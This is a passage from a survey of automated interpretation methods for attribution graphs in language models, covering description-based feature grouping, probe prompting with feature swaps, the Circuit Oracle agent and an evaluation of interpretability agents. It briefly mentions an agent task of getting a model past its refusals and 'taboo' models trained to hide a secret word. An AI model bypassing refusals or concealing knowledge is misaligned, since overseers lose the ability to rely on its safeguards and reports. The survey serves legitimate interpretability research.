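1. GPT-5 mini reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups for them.
2. It assigns the remaining features to these groups, 50 at a time. It can add a new group, but the instructions discourage this.
3. It reviews the result, renames unclear groups, moves misplaced features and dissolves groups that it considers irrelevant.

Features that fit no group stay ungrouped. So do most features for grammar or sentence structure, unless the prompt is about grammar. The last pass also collects features for the wrong sense of a word. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph is active on "capital" in texts about loans and investment, so under these rules it belongs in a group called "capital (general)".

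The rules make a graph easier to read, but they also restrict the kinds of explanation it can lead to. GPT-5 mini drops groups that have no clear connection to the prompt's chain of reasoning or to the predicted answer. If a component matters for an unexpected reason, its description will look irrelevant, and GPT-5 mini may well drop it.

### Comparison with human groups

Patel and colleagues compared their groups with 15 human-annotated graphs from a demonstration of *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source library for finding and checking circuits of features. The prompts for these graphs include the sport that Michael Jordan plays (in English, French and Spanish), analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: Europe:", two small sums and some verb agreement questions.

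The named groups were scored in two ways. In feature detection, a language model sees a group's name and ten feature descriptions, and has to pick the one description that belongs to the group. Guessing gives 10 per cent. In text detection, the model sees the name and ten excerpts with the active tokens marked, and has to pick the five that come from features in the group. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

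| Groups | Features grouped per graph | Groups per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 200 features | 88.5 | 8.1 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |

GPT-5 mini clearly scores highest on feature detection, but this test only compares text with text. GPT-5 mini wrote the descriptions, grouped similar ones and named each group after its members, so it should be easy to match a name to one of those descriptions. If it had described every Texas feature as a feature for France, the "France" group would score just as well. Human annotators can also group features that play the same role but have quite different descriptions, which would lower their score. The 93.4 per cent score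 also depends on including more than 100 of the weaker features. With only the top 50, which is closer to what the human annotators grouped, the score is 80.8 per cent.

Text detection is stronger evidence because it uses excerpts on which the features were really active. A "France" group made of Texas features would fail it. GPT-5 mini and the human annotators score about the same, since a gap of a point or two isn't meaningful with only 15 prompts. This supports the claim of Patel and colleagues that their groups are as interpretable as human ones, if "interpretable" means that a group's name indicates which texts activate its features. The method also does well to match the human annotators' score when it groups six times as many features as they did. But the excerpts are examples of strong activation, like those GPT-5 mini used to write the descriptions, so the score doesn't test whether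 the names fit weaker activity or the features' effects on the output.

Patel and colleagues got roughly the same ordering when they repeated the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. This addresses the possible objection that GPT-5 mini scores its own wording too highly. With Claude, text detection was 70.9 per cent for the automatic groups and 72.0 per cent for the human ones.

The descriptions were less reliable than the groups. Given the raw evidence for a feature and ten descriptions, GPT-5 mini picked the right description 79.9 per cent of the time. Some of the errors are probably harmless, because a graph can contain several features for the same concept, and their descriptions may be interchangeable.

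### The middle step in questions about capitals

For a test with a known answer, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts modeled on the Dallas one, half about American states and half about other countries. For example, the graph for "The capital of the country containing Toronto is" should contain a group for Canada, the middle step. They searched the group names for the state or country and corrected the matches by hand, because a search for "Portugal" misses a group called "Portuguese". They found the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs.

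This result is less secure than it looks, because GPT-5 mini is given the prompt when it describes the features, and both the prompt and the model's top predicted answers when it groups them. Anyone who reads "Toronto" and "Ottawa" can come up with "Canada" without looking at the features. The instructions require group names to come from the descriptions and not from the prompt, but that doesn't guarantee that GPT-5 mini complies. They also encourage specific names, for example by preferring "say California" to "say a place". So the most likely problem is that GPT-5 mini gives a group too specific a name, rather than inventing the group from nothing. For example, it may take a feature for southern states in general, see "Birmingham" in the prompt, and call it "Alabama".

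A direct control would be to give GPT-5 mini mismatched prompts and features, such as a prompt about Anchorage with the features from the Birmingham graph. If it still produced a group for Alabama, the name would have come from the features, whereas a group for Alaska would have been named from general knowledge. Running this on all 100 prompts would cost between $5 and $60, but Patel and colleagues don't report such a control. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, covered later in this survey, deals with guessed explanations more directly.

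Two other results suggest that GPT-5 mini doesn't simply write what could be guessed from the prompt. First, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gemma's raw neurons, building the graphs with the ADAG code of Arora and colleagues and leaving the describing and grouping steps unchanged. For the prompt about Burlington, the transcoder graph has a group for Vermont but the neuron graph doesn't, although GPT-5 mini saw the same prompt both times. If it had relied on the prompt alone, Vermont should have appeared in both. Second, GPT-5 mini failed on addition, where it could have given a textbook method but didn't.

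Interventions guard better against guessing, because a group's name can't change Gemma's output. Patel and colleagues intervened on the middle-step groups and also amplified them, excluding graphs where the automatic name search had missed the group. If amplifying a group called "Alabama" pushes the model towards "Montgomery", some of its features must carry information about the state, regardless of GPT-5 mini's prior knowledge. But this doesn't show that every feature belongs in the group, since one strong Alabama feature could produce the effect even if the rest were irrelevant.

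The neuron rerun also shows how much the method depends on readable components. GPT-5 mini grouped 60.2 per cent of transcoder features but only 21.6 per cent of neurons. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. But part of the difference comes from the set-up. They kept about 148 neurons per graph and only about 45 transcoder features, to get similar numbers of grouped components, and the larger set probably includes more components that hardly matter. Neurons may also have a clear role that doesn't show in the text around them, which is the argument for ADAG's attribution profiles.

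### Addition

Addition is a harder test because the concepts that matter aren't words in the prompt or the answer. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found separate paths for the final digit and the rough size of a sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 sums of two- and three-digit numbers, then had a language model classify the 1,885 resulting group names.

| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
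|---|---|---|
| Tokens on the surface, such as a digit or the plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The graph for 114 + 405 has no group for carrying, for the size of the answer or for looking up a single-digit sum. The groups in the two graphs that the paper shows have names such as "digit tokens", "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'".

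Yet the groups scored well, with 87 per cent on feature detection and 70 per cent on text detection across 20 of these graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. The same must be true of the scores on the 15 human-annotated graphs, so matching human annotators on text detection doesn't show that the automatic groups explain the computation equally well.

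Patel and colleagues suspect that better describing and grouping steps could fix the problem. The describing step seems more important, because example texts may not reveal which sums a feature is for, as with the addition features that Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled. If a feature is described only as "digits in dates and prices", no method of grouping descriptions will recover the sum, so the description has to be based on different evidence.

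### Layer, position and influence

To group the features, GPT-5 mini receives an identifier and a description for each one. The instructions don't use a feature's position in the model or its connections, and its influence on the output affects only how early GPT-5 mini processes it.

A method that groups features by description will tend to merge features that have nearly the same description but different jobs. In 114 + 405, the first 4 stands for four and the second for four hundred, so features for "the digit 4" at those two positions play different roles in the sum. Similarly, in the Dallas graph, a Texas feature active in an early layer on the word "Dallas" and one active in a late layer on "is" may belong to different steps, and steering them as one group would mix the effects of those steps.

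Leaving out the edges matters most for the explanation as a whole. Groups called "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin" suggest that the model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the same names would fit a model that went directly from Dallas to Austin and activated Texas features as a side effect. A reader can check the edges, since the groups are built on an ordinary attribution graph, but the automatic part of the method doesn't do this.

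### Searching a thousand Wikipedia graphs

When annotation takes little effort, researchers can look for interesting computations without deciding beforehand what to study. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, half of them with the preceding sentence as context. They kept only cases in which Gemma's most likely next word was correct, had a probability of at most 80 per cent, and was not a word like "the". One example is "The Cold War also saw a nuclear arms race between the two", which Gemma completes with "superpowers". A workshop version of the paper used 200 graphs.

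After annotating the graphs, they had a language model rate each one from 1 to 10 on five qualities:

- a hidden middle step, such as Texas in the Dallas graph
- several computations running side by side or competing
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not have predicted
- anything else worth a researcher's attention

The search narrowed the 1,000 graphs to ten for human review, and two of those were interesting. Reading a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so reviewing ten takes 10 to 20 hours, compared with at least 1,000 hours for the whole set. Annotating all 1,000 graphs cost between $50 and $600, which is reasonable even for two interesting graphs. It is less clear what the search missed. Reading ten random graphs from the other 990 would give a first idea of whether the ratings did better than chance.

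The rater will probably miss some cases. It sees the prompt, the answer, the group names and descriptions of the most influential features, but no edges, so it has to infer a "chain" of reasoning from the text alone. The grouping step has also already removed much of what seemed unrelated to the prompt, where an unexpected mechanism would be most likely to appear.

In one of the two finds, a sentence about a river, the model seemed to plan, meaning that it computed a later word in advance and chose the words before it accordingly. The features in the graph are some evidence for this, but the rating adds little, because the rater's instructions mention planning candidate words as an example of what to look for. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter standard from Hanna and Ameisen's work on whether language models plan rhymes, which requires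 that the model represent the planned word before producing it and that this representation affect what the model writes.

A group of features for the later word that is active at an earlier position would meet the first condition. But the group could also be active simply because the sentence is about rivers, since features for related words tend to activate together. To test the second condition, a researcher would have to suppress the group and see whether the words leading up to the later word change. Without that experiment, planning is only a reasonable hypothesis about the river sentence.

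Another way to search many graphs is to use their edges instead of their labels. *applying network motif analysis to transformer attribution*, a LessWrong post, borrows a technique from systems biology for finding small patterns of connection that recur across networks. Its software runs on any graph from Neuronpedia. Patterns of connection don't show what a graph is about, but they keep the information that sorting by description discards, so it could be useful to check the results of each approach against the other.

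### Circuit Oracle: agents that walk through a graph

A researcher often has one question about a graph and doesn't need all of it annotated. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026), presented at two workshops of the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a system of several agents that answers questions such as "Is this prediction driven by spurious features?" The agents move through the attribution graph node by node, using tools to look up information. On the Dallas graph, an agent asked about the role of Texas could start at "Austin", follow the strongest edges backwards, and read the descriptions of the features it reached.

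The agents are language models without special training. For each kind of task, Tan and colleagues write a "skill", a set of plain-English instructions and suitable tools. One tool steers transcoder features, so an agent can test a guess by intervening rather than having to rely on descriptions. Intervening and using edges both address weaknesses of sorting by description. But the answer covers only the part of the graph the agents chose to visit.

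Tan and colleagues tested the system on three tasks, including getting a model past its refusals and finding spurious features in the circuit behind a probe. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to detect something such as toxicity, and it can be accurate for the wrong reason. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces probe scores back to transcoder features. In one of its examples, a feature for comparison questions with several options helps separate prompts that need reasoning from simple factual ones. A probe that relied on that feature might fail on a hard question in a different format.

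The remaining task was to extract hidden knowledge from "taboo" models. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained such a model to describe a secret word without ever stating it. Success is hard to judge because the model's descriptions are clues to the word. An agent that reads "it has leaves and a trunk" can answer "tree" without using the graph.

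*Current activation oracles are hard to use* raises the same problem for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle may get a correct answer from nearby text it has recovered, and reading that text would work as well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines related problems for agents that explain circuits.

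Tan and colleagues report that Circuit Oracle was comparable to or better than specialised methods that don't use the attribution graph, on all three tasks. This is a good result for a single general system, but weaker evidence that the graph helps. Where the system was only comparable, a method without the graph would have worked about as well, and even a clear win could come from the agents' persistence or the steering tool. Running the same agents with the same tools on a graph with shuffled edges would separate these explanations by showing how much worse the answers get.

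## Probe prompting: grouping features by test prompts and checking them by swaps

Probe prompting groups features by how they respond to a few short test prompts, whereas Patel and colleagues sort them by their written descriptions. Birardi (2025) introduced the method in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* and applied it to five graphs without any interventions. In a revised version from June 2026, Birardi and Paulo added about 45,000 interventions to test whether the groups change the output as expected from their names. Both versions study Gemma-2-2B with a public cross-layer transcoder.

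### From test prompts to named groups

The method has five steps.

1. Build an attribution graph for the prompt and keep the most influential features. By default, these are the features that together carry 95 per cent of the total influence.
2. Have a language model list the concepts in the prompt, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and write four or five probe prompts about them. One probe for the Dallas prompt is "entity: A city in Texas, USA is Dallas".
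3. Run the probes through Gemma and record each feature's activation at every token.
4. Summarise each feature's responses in a few numbers. These include the token on which it is most active in each probe (its peak), how often the peak falls on the same word, and how concentrated the activity is.
5. Use fixed rules to give each feature one of four roles and a name. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

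The measure of concentration is (peak − mean) / peak. If a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the mean is 2 and the result is 0.8. If they are 6, 8, 10, 9 and 7, the mean is 8 and the result is 0.2.

The rules distinguish content words, such as "Texas", from function words, such as "is" and "the". The table gives the main rules as Birardi first published them.

| Role | Main rule | Name |
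|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | peaks on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | that word, such as "Texas" |
| Concept | peaks on several content words with related meanings | the word with the highest peak |
| Relationship | activity spread over the sentence (concentration below 0.45) | the word with the most activity overall, such as "(capital) related" |
| Say X | in layer 7 or later, peaks on function words in at least half the probes | usually the next content word, such as "Say (Austin)" |

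A layer 20 feature that is most active on "is" and "the" shows why a single prompt can mislead. Someone who saw it activate on the last word of the Dallas prompt might take it for a detector of "is", or for a "say Austin" feature, since "Austin" comes next. The probes put the same function words before other content words. The feature's activation is highest, at 63, right before the word "capital", so its name under the rules is "Say (capital)".

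The "Say X" rule names a feature based on where it is active, without measuring its effect on the output, so the name can be too specific. Fifteen features are named "Say (Austin)" in the graph for the Dallas prompt and "Say (Sacramento)" in the graph for the Oakland prompt. Birardi and Paulo count these changes as appropriate because the name follows the answer. But a transcoder feature always writes the same output vectors, scaled by its activation, so its direct effect can't favour Austin on one prompt and Sacramento on the other. These features more likely promote capital cities in general, or do something else needed for both prompts. Adding a probe about Sacramento to the Dallas set would probably have exposed the mistake.

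### What the fixed rules make possible

The language model only proposes concepts and writes the probes, and a person can review both before the measurements start. Ordinary code does the rest, and the same measurements always lead to the same labels. A reader who doubts a label can look up the feature's peaks and see which threshold put it in its group. With GPT-5 mini's groups, a reader can only ask the model for a reason, which may not be the real one.

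This openness also makes errors in the method easier to find. Under the written rules, a feature that peaks on "of" should take its name from the preceding word, which is "capital" in "capital of Texas". Birardi acknowledges that his 2025 code used the following word instead. A similar bias in a language model would be much harder to correct, because no single line of code would contain the error.

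The method is also less affected by a language model's guesses than sorting by description is. A language model that reads "Dallas" will propose Texas as a concept whether or not Gemma uses it, but a Texas group only appears if some features in the graph respond to "Texas" in the probes. These features were already active on the original prompt, which doesn't mention Texas, so the group is evidence that Gemma represents something connected with Texas.

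The main disadvantage is that a name has to be a word from the prompts, so no feature can be named "southern states" or "sums ending in 5" unless that wording appears there. The rules shorten names of several words to the first one, which turns "New York" into "New". They also depend on lists of function words for each language. When Birardi used English probes on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", the method produced no valid groups, and it remained unreliable after he added French probes and words.

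Moving any of the four main thresholds up or down by 10 per cent changed the role of at most 1.5 per cent of features, so the roles are not very sensitive to the exact values. The choice of four roles is harder to defend. When Birardi and Paulo ran standard clustering methods on about 8,000 features, the methods selected between 8 and 13 clusters, and the features in the dictionary role fell into two separate populations. The two researchers describe the four roles as a deliberately coarse summary.

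### Coverage of the Dallas graph

In the Dallas graph, the method puts 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. This gives a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the human version.

Most of this advantage probably comes from size, since the automatic version includes about 20 times as many features. The scores also can't show whether the features are in the right groups. In 2025, Birardi grouped the same 39 nodes of a graph about Michael Jordan in three different ways, and both scores barely changed.

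He therefore compared the groupings by how similarly the features within each group behaved. On average, 42.5 per cent of the features in a probe-prompting group shared a peak token, compared with 18.3 per cent when he clustered features by the similarity of their activations. But probe prompting uses peak tokens to form its groups, so its higher score on this measure is unsurprising.

### Swapping one answer for another

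Interventions are a more independent test, because the rules never use a feature's measured effect on the output. They are also more demanding than label scores, which can be high even for features of random networks. Lindsey and colleagues had replaced Claude 3.5 Haiku's Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Birardi and Paulo turned this into a standard test that they could run on every pair of prompts of the same kind.

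Suppose the source prompt is about Dallas and the target is Oakland. The test then runs as follows.

1. Run Gemma on the Dallas prompt.
2. Multiply the features in the Dallas groups by −2. This reverses their contribution instead of merely removing it.
3. Amplify the features in the Oakland groups, by a factor of 20 unless the search described below finds a better one.
4. Let Gemma write ten tokens, and check whether they contain "Sacramento".

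If the labels are right, the swap should make Gemma answer a question about Dallas with the capital of California. Attention can change during the swap, so the test is stricter than one with frozen attention.

A swap counts as a success if the output contains the full answer or any distinctive word from it, or if the output's first token is part of the answer. For example, "Harper" anywhere in the output is enough when the answer is "Nelle Harper Lee". Birardi and Paulo chose this lenient rule after reading through outputs marked as failures and finding that most were correct answers worded slightly differently. They apply the same rule to the controls, and in three of the four domains swaps with random features almost never succeed, so the rule can't be producing many false successes there.

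Each swap also requires choosing which groups to use. For state capitals, the groups concern the city, the state or the capital, so there are seven possible combinations of one, two or all three. Birardi and Paulo try all seven for every pair of prompts, search for a suitable strength, and keep the best result.

Searching over strengths is useful because too strong an intervention turns the output into nonsense. When the target was Oklahoma, a factor of 20 often produced a fragment of computer code followed by "Oklahoma, is Tulsa". Reducing the factor to 5 produced "Oklahoma City" and fixed 37 of 42 such pairs.

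To find a workable strength, the search measures how far the intervention shifts Gemma's probabilities for the next token, using a quantity called KL divergence. In a sample of 30 swaps, none succeeded when the divergence was 12 or more. It rises roughly in a straight line with the strength M:

divergence ≈ a × M + b

For a swap from Kansas to Oklahoma, a is 0.318 and b is 8.28, so the divergence reaches 12 at a strength of about 11.7. The search then tries 80 per cent of that strength, rounded down to 9. For a swap from Hawaii to Oklahoma, b alone is 13.69, already above 12, so no amplification is weak enough and the search stops.

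### Random features and influential features

Disturbing hundreds of features at once could change the answer whatever their labels were. Birardi and Paulo use two controls to rule this out.

One control replaces the labelled features with random ones. For each pair of prompts, it uses three random sets drawn from outside all the named groups, each with the same number of features in each layer as the labelled set. If these sets worked as well as the labelled set, the labels would add nothing.

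However, the random features may matter less to the output than the labelled ones, so the other control matches the labelled features' total influence. The researchers add up the influence of the labelled features they used for a pair, then take features from the top of the influence ranking until they reach the same total. For example, if the labelled set has 100 features with a total influence of 0.07, and the 20 most influential features in the graph also add up to 0.07, those 20 form the control.

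The random control sets match the number of features but not their influence, while the influence-matched control sets usually contain far fewer features. Both controls get a search over strengths, but not over the seven combinations of groups.

### Turning 49 states into Texas

The Dallas graph is the only one in the study that a person had also annotated, so it allows a direct comparison with human labels. Birardi and Paulo took the prompts for the other 49 states as sources and tried to make Gemma answer "Austin" to each. They always used their automatic groups to suppress the source, and varied only the features they amplified.

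| Amplified features | States switched to "Austin" | Average number amplified | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe-prompting groups | 40 | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 | 100 | 0.146 |
| Top 21 by influence | 3 | 21 | 0.073 |
| Top 200 by influence | 1 | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

The difference between 40 and 38 is too small to matter, so the automatic groups do about as well as the human ones. But the human groups need only four amplified features on average, while the automatic groups need almost a hundred. The human groups also work at lower strengths, with a median tuned factor of 2.0 compared with 4.1. A person evidently picked a few features that carry most of the relevant information, and the automatic groups contain many that add little.

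The comparison with the top 100 features is convincing because the labelled set has no advantage in size or influence. The top 100 have twice the total influence and still switch only six states. A feature can strongly influence the answer without being specific to Texas, for example by representing that the sentence is about to name something.

The paper's main text describes the condition with no successes as "random", but the appendix shows that it used the human-selected features with their labels shuffled. This makes it a better control for the choice of combinations, because the shuffled groups had the same seven combinations and the same search over strengths. Trying many settings is therefore not enough by itself to produce a success. However, the shuffled groups had less than a third of the influence of the correctly labelled ones, so they may have failed partly because the interventions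 were weaker.

Success depends heavily on the choice of combination. In an earlier run, Birardi and Paulo narrowed the top-100 set to features with suitable automatic labels and tried the same seven combinations. The narrowed set succeeded for 69 per cent of states instead of 12. They rejected this version as a control because it used the labels, but it suggests that the labels are useful mainly for leaving out features that interfere.

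### Four kinds of question

Birardi and Paulo then ran the swaps in both directions for every pair of prompts in four domains: state capitals, book authors, company founders, and painters' first names. The table gives the share of successful swaps. "Default" means all groups at the standard strengths, and "best" means the most successful setting for each pair.

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled, default | Random, default | Labelled, best | Random, best | Influence-matched |
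|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 4.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 0.0% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 23.5% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Two entries in the last column don't cover all the pairs. For company founders, the appendix gives a total of 132 pairs, but its success rates and its count of 44 pairs on which only the labelled features worked fit a total of 90. If the total is 90, the labelled features succeeded on 45 pairs and the influence-matched features on one. For paintings, the control covers 56 pairs. The labelled features succeeded on nine and the influence-matched features on four, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23).

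The 0.7 per cent for random features on state capitals must also be wrong. At the default strength, 4.6 per cent of 7,350 random attempts succeeded, or about 338. With three attempts per pair, those successes must cover at least 113 of the 2,450 pairs. The share of pairs whose best result is a success must therefore be at least 4.6 per cent, and could be about 14 per cent, even before any search over strengths. The correct figure would still be far below 72.8 per cent.

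Random features usually suppressed the original answer. They did so in 88 per cent of attempts on books, compared with 64 per cent for the labelled features. The figures were 87 and 64 per cent for company founders, and 74 and 38 per cent for paintings. The labelled features suppressed the answer more often only for state capitals, by 93 to 83 per cent. If researchers remove a large set of features and the answer disappears, they therefore learn very little about the labels. Producing a particular new answer is much harder, because the amplified features have to make that answer more likely than any other output from Gemma.

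### How much the choice of setting adds

Counting only the best result for each pair makes the method look better, most of all for books, where the success rate rises from 6.7 to 77.8 per cent. Tuning the strength accounts for at most about 12 percentage points in any domain, so most of the rise comes from choosing among the seven combinations. Birardi and Paulo explain that features tied to the words of the prompt, such as the book's title, interfere with the answer, so leaving them out helps. This is plausible, but the labels don't predict which combination will work for a given pair.

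The extra attempts could inflate the success rates, as a rough calculation shows. Each labelled pair gets seven combinations, each tried at the default strength and a tuned one, which makes at least 14 attempts. Random features succeed 4.6 per cent of the time on state capitals. If every attempt had that success rate and the attempts were independent, 1 − 0.954^14, or 48 per cent, of pairs would succeed at least once. The real attempts overlap heavily, so this overstates the effect, but the 72.8 per cent for state capitals is clearly less impressive than it looks. The same calculation gives 7 per cent for company founders, where the random rate is 0.5 per cent. For books, none of the 270 random attempts succeeded, so luck over 14 attempts can't plausibly explain a success rate of 77.8 per cent.

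The default columns avoid the problem because the settings are fixed for both sides. The labelled features win in every domain there too, although they succeed in only six of 90 pairs for books. The researchers could have kept most of the benefit of the search by choosing one combination on half of the books and using it for the other half.

The results on books, company founders and paintings are also the stronger evidence because these tasks were new to the method. Birardi set the thresholds by hand on a few pilot circuits, some of which were also in his 2025 evaluation. He relied heavily on the Dallas and Oakland prompts, and the later work found that this pair shares more features than about 93% of all pairs of states.

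The three later domains are small, however. The 90 pairs for books come from only ten books, each used as the target nine times. One book's good groups can produce nine successes, so the pairs aren't independent. The paper's extremely small p-values, such as 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ for books, are valid only if the pairs are independent. The book results show only that the method found useful groups for most of ten prompts.

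In its abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* claims that the labelled groups have the predicted steering behaviour in all four domains. This claim is too strong for paintings, where more than 80 per cent of the swaps failed even at their best setting. Birardi and Paulo rate this domain as weak and suggest several reasons. A painter's first name, such as "Claude", has many other associations, and the groups for the painter and the first name overlap. Also, about 17 per cent of the nodes in these graphs are error nodes, which the method can't label or steer.

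### What a successful swap leaves open

A successful swap tests the features only as a set, as does amplifying one of Patel and colleagues' groups. In a test with Facebook as the target, Birardi and Paulo amplified the most influential 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 67 features, at four strengths, and never got the answer "Mark Zuckerberg". Only the full set produced it. The other 57 features clearly contributed, but the test can't show which of them belong in the group.

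Some failed swaps reveal more about the labels than successful ones do. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, Gemma wrote "Kansas is Hutchinson", naming a Kansas city that isn't the capital. The features in the Kansas group therefore seem to represent Kansan cities in general. The label is nearly right, but a test that only checked for "Topeka", the capital, would count this swap as a failure.

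A swap also doesn't show how Gemma normally reaches its answer. If the amplified set contains features that promote "Sacramento" directly, Gemma can produce the word without using the California features. The swap would then succeed whether Gemma normally identifies the state first or goes straight from the city to the capital. The interventions are also much stronger than anything in ordinary use, so they show what the features can do at that strength, which may differ from what they do on the original prompt.

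Amplifying only the group named "California" and changing the question could test the middle step. Given "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is", Gemma should answer "Los Angeles" if the group represents the state. If Gemma answers "Sacramento", the group mainly promotes that one word, and its label is wrong even though the original swap succeeded.

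## An agent measured against published circuit analyses

Swaps and ablations test how a group of components affects the output, but they can't show that the group's label is accurate. One way to check a label is to compare it with an explanation that experts have already published. Haklay and colleagues did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026). They built an agent that explains the parts of a circuit by running its own experiments, and scored its explanations against six published analyses. The scores looked good, but most of the paper explains why they are weaker evidence than they seem.

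### The indirect-object circuit

The best known of the six circuits is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gets about 80 per cent of these prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. On their account, the circuit works roughly as follows.

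1. Duplicate-token heads register that "John" has appeared before. Previous-token heads and induction heads, which recognise repeated sequences, provide the same information by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to turn later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
4. Negative name-mover heads work against the name movers and make the answer less confident, possibly as a hedge against large errors.

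Haklay and colleagues exclude the seventh class, the backup name movers, from their comparison, which leaves 18 heads in six groups. Wang and colleagues tested their explanation with interventions and acknowledged that the results also pointed to gaps in it.

### How the agent investigates a head

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1 with tools and a long list of instructions. It is given one component at a time, such as head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), so it doesn't have to find the circuit. It starts with example prompts, the token position to study, and initial results from two of its tools. One tool lists the tokens that a head attends to, and another applies the logit lens to the head's output. A third patches in the head's value from a different prompt and reports how the output probabilities change.

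After each round of results, Claude writes two to five hypotheses and designs experiments to choose between them. It can write new prompts, and its instructions require some patching. When it settles on an explanation, it summarises the component's role in one to three sentences. Once every component has a description, a further step groups the components and names each group.

The paper prints part of the run for head 9.9, a name mover. On the first three prompts, the head put between 81 and 87 per cent of its attention on the person who wasn't giving anything. Claude considered whether the head responded only to giving, preferred the first name, or tracked whoever wasn't acting. It then tried other verbs ("talked to", "listened to"), reversed the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and promotes that person's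 name.

Claude's explanation is close to the published role, but it adds claims that the published account doesn't make. Claude says the head fails on companies and celestial bodies, which would be a useful discovery if true. It also says that patching the head doesn't transfer specific names, which is hard to reconcile with a head that copies names. Finally, it says the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments could show.

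### Six circuits and a judge

The table lists the six tasks, with the number of components and groups in each published answer.

| Task | Model | What the model has to do | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | name the recipient | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | name the recipient | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32 | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
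| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | finish "CE" with "O" for Chief Executive Officer | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | give the colour of one of several objects | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | Llama-7B | say which object is in a given box | 61 heads | 4 |

GPT-5 acted as the judge. Accuracy measures whether a component's description matches the role that the experts reported. A separate score measures how well the agent's groups agree with the published ones. If Claude put name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together but placed 10.0, also a name mover, with the induction heads, it would lose credit for 10.0.

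By these measures, the agent appeared competitive with the experts. But Haklay and colleagues found that a one-shot system did about as well, though it also used Claude and couldn't revise its hypotheses based on experimental results. Either the agent's extra experiments added little, or the scores can't measure what they added.

Some evidence for the first explanation comes from a separate agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built to label features, which also only matched a one-shot method. They report that in several runs the agent reached a correct label partway through, kept refining it, and ended with a worse one. Early findings got lost as the record of the investigation grew. The evidence for the second explanation comes from the comparison itself, starting with the published answers.

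### When the expert label may be wrong

In the Pythia version of the indirect-object circuit, the answer key describes head 2.6 as a previous-token head, which copies information from the token just before. Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of 150 texts. An agent that accurately reported this mixed behaviour could lose points.

The label comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which studied how circuits change as a model trains. Its main finding was that the overall algorithm often stays the same even when the components that carry it out change. That finding can hold even if the label for one head is inaccurate, but the inaccuracy matters when someone uses the label as the correct answer to a question about that head alone.

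Entity tracking has the same problem on a larger scale. The published analysis labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the box that the question is about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 heads on 500 examples after their systems' output conflicted with this label. For 28 of the heads, the correct object was the token that received the most attention in fewer than half of the examples.

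| Head | Attends most to the correct object | Output most favours a wrong object from the prompt | Patching makes the correct object more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 29.7 | 28% | 61% | 9% |

The last column gives the share of examples in which replacing the head's value with one from another prompt raised the probability of the correct object by at least 1 per cent. A high figure would suggest that the head normally lowers that probability. No head exceeded 18 per cent, so this test gives much less reason to doubt the label than the other two. The attention test is also strict, because a head can put most of its attention on an uninformative token and still copy something useful from other tokens. The label may be fair for the group as a whole, but heads 15.5 and 24.5 clearly don't behave alike.

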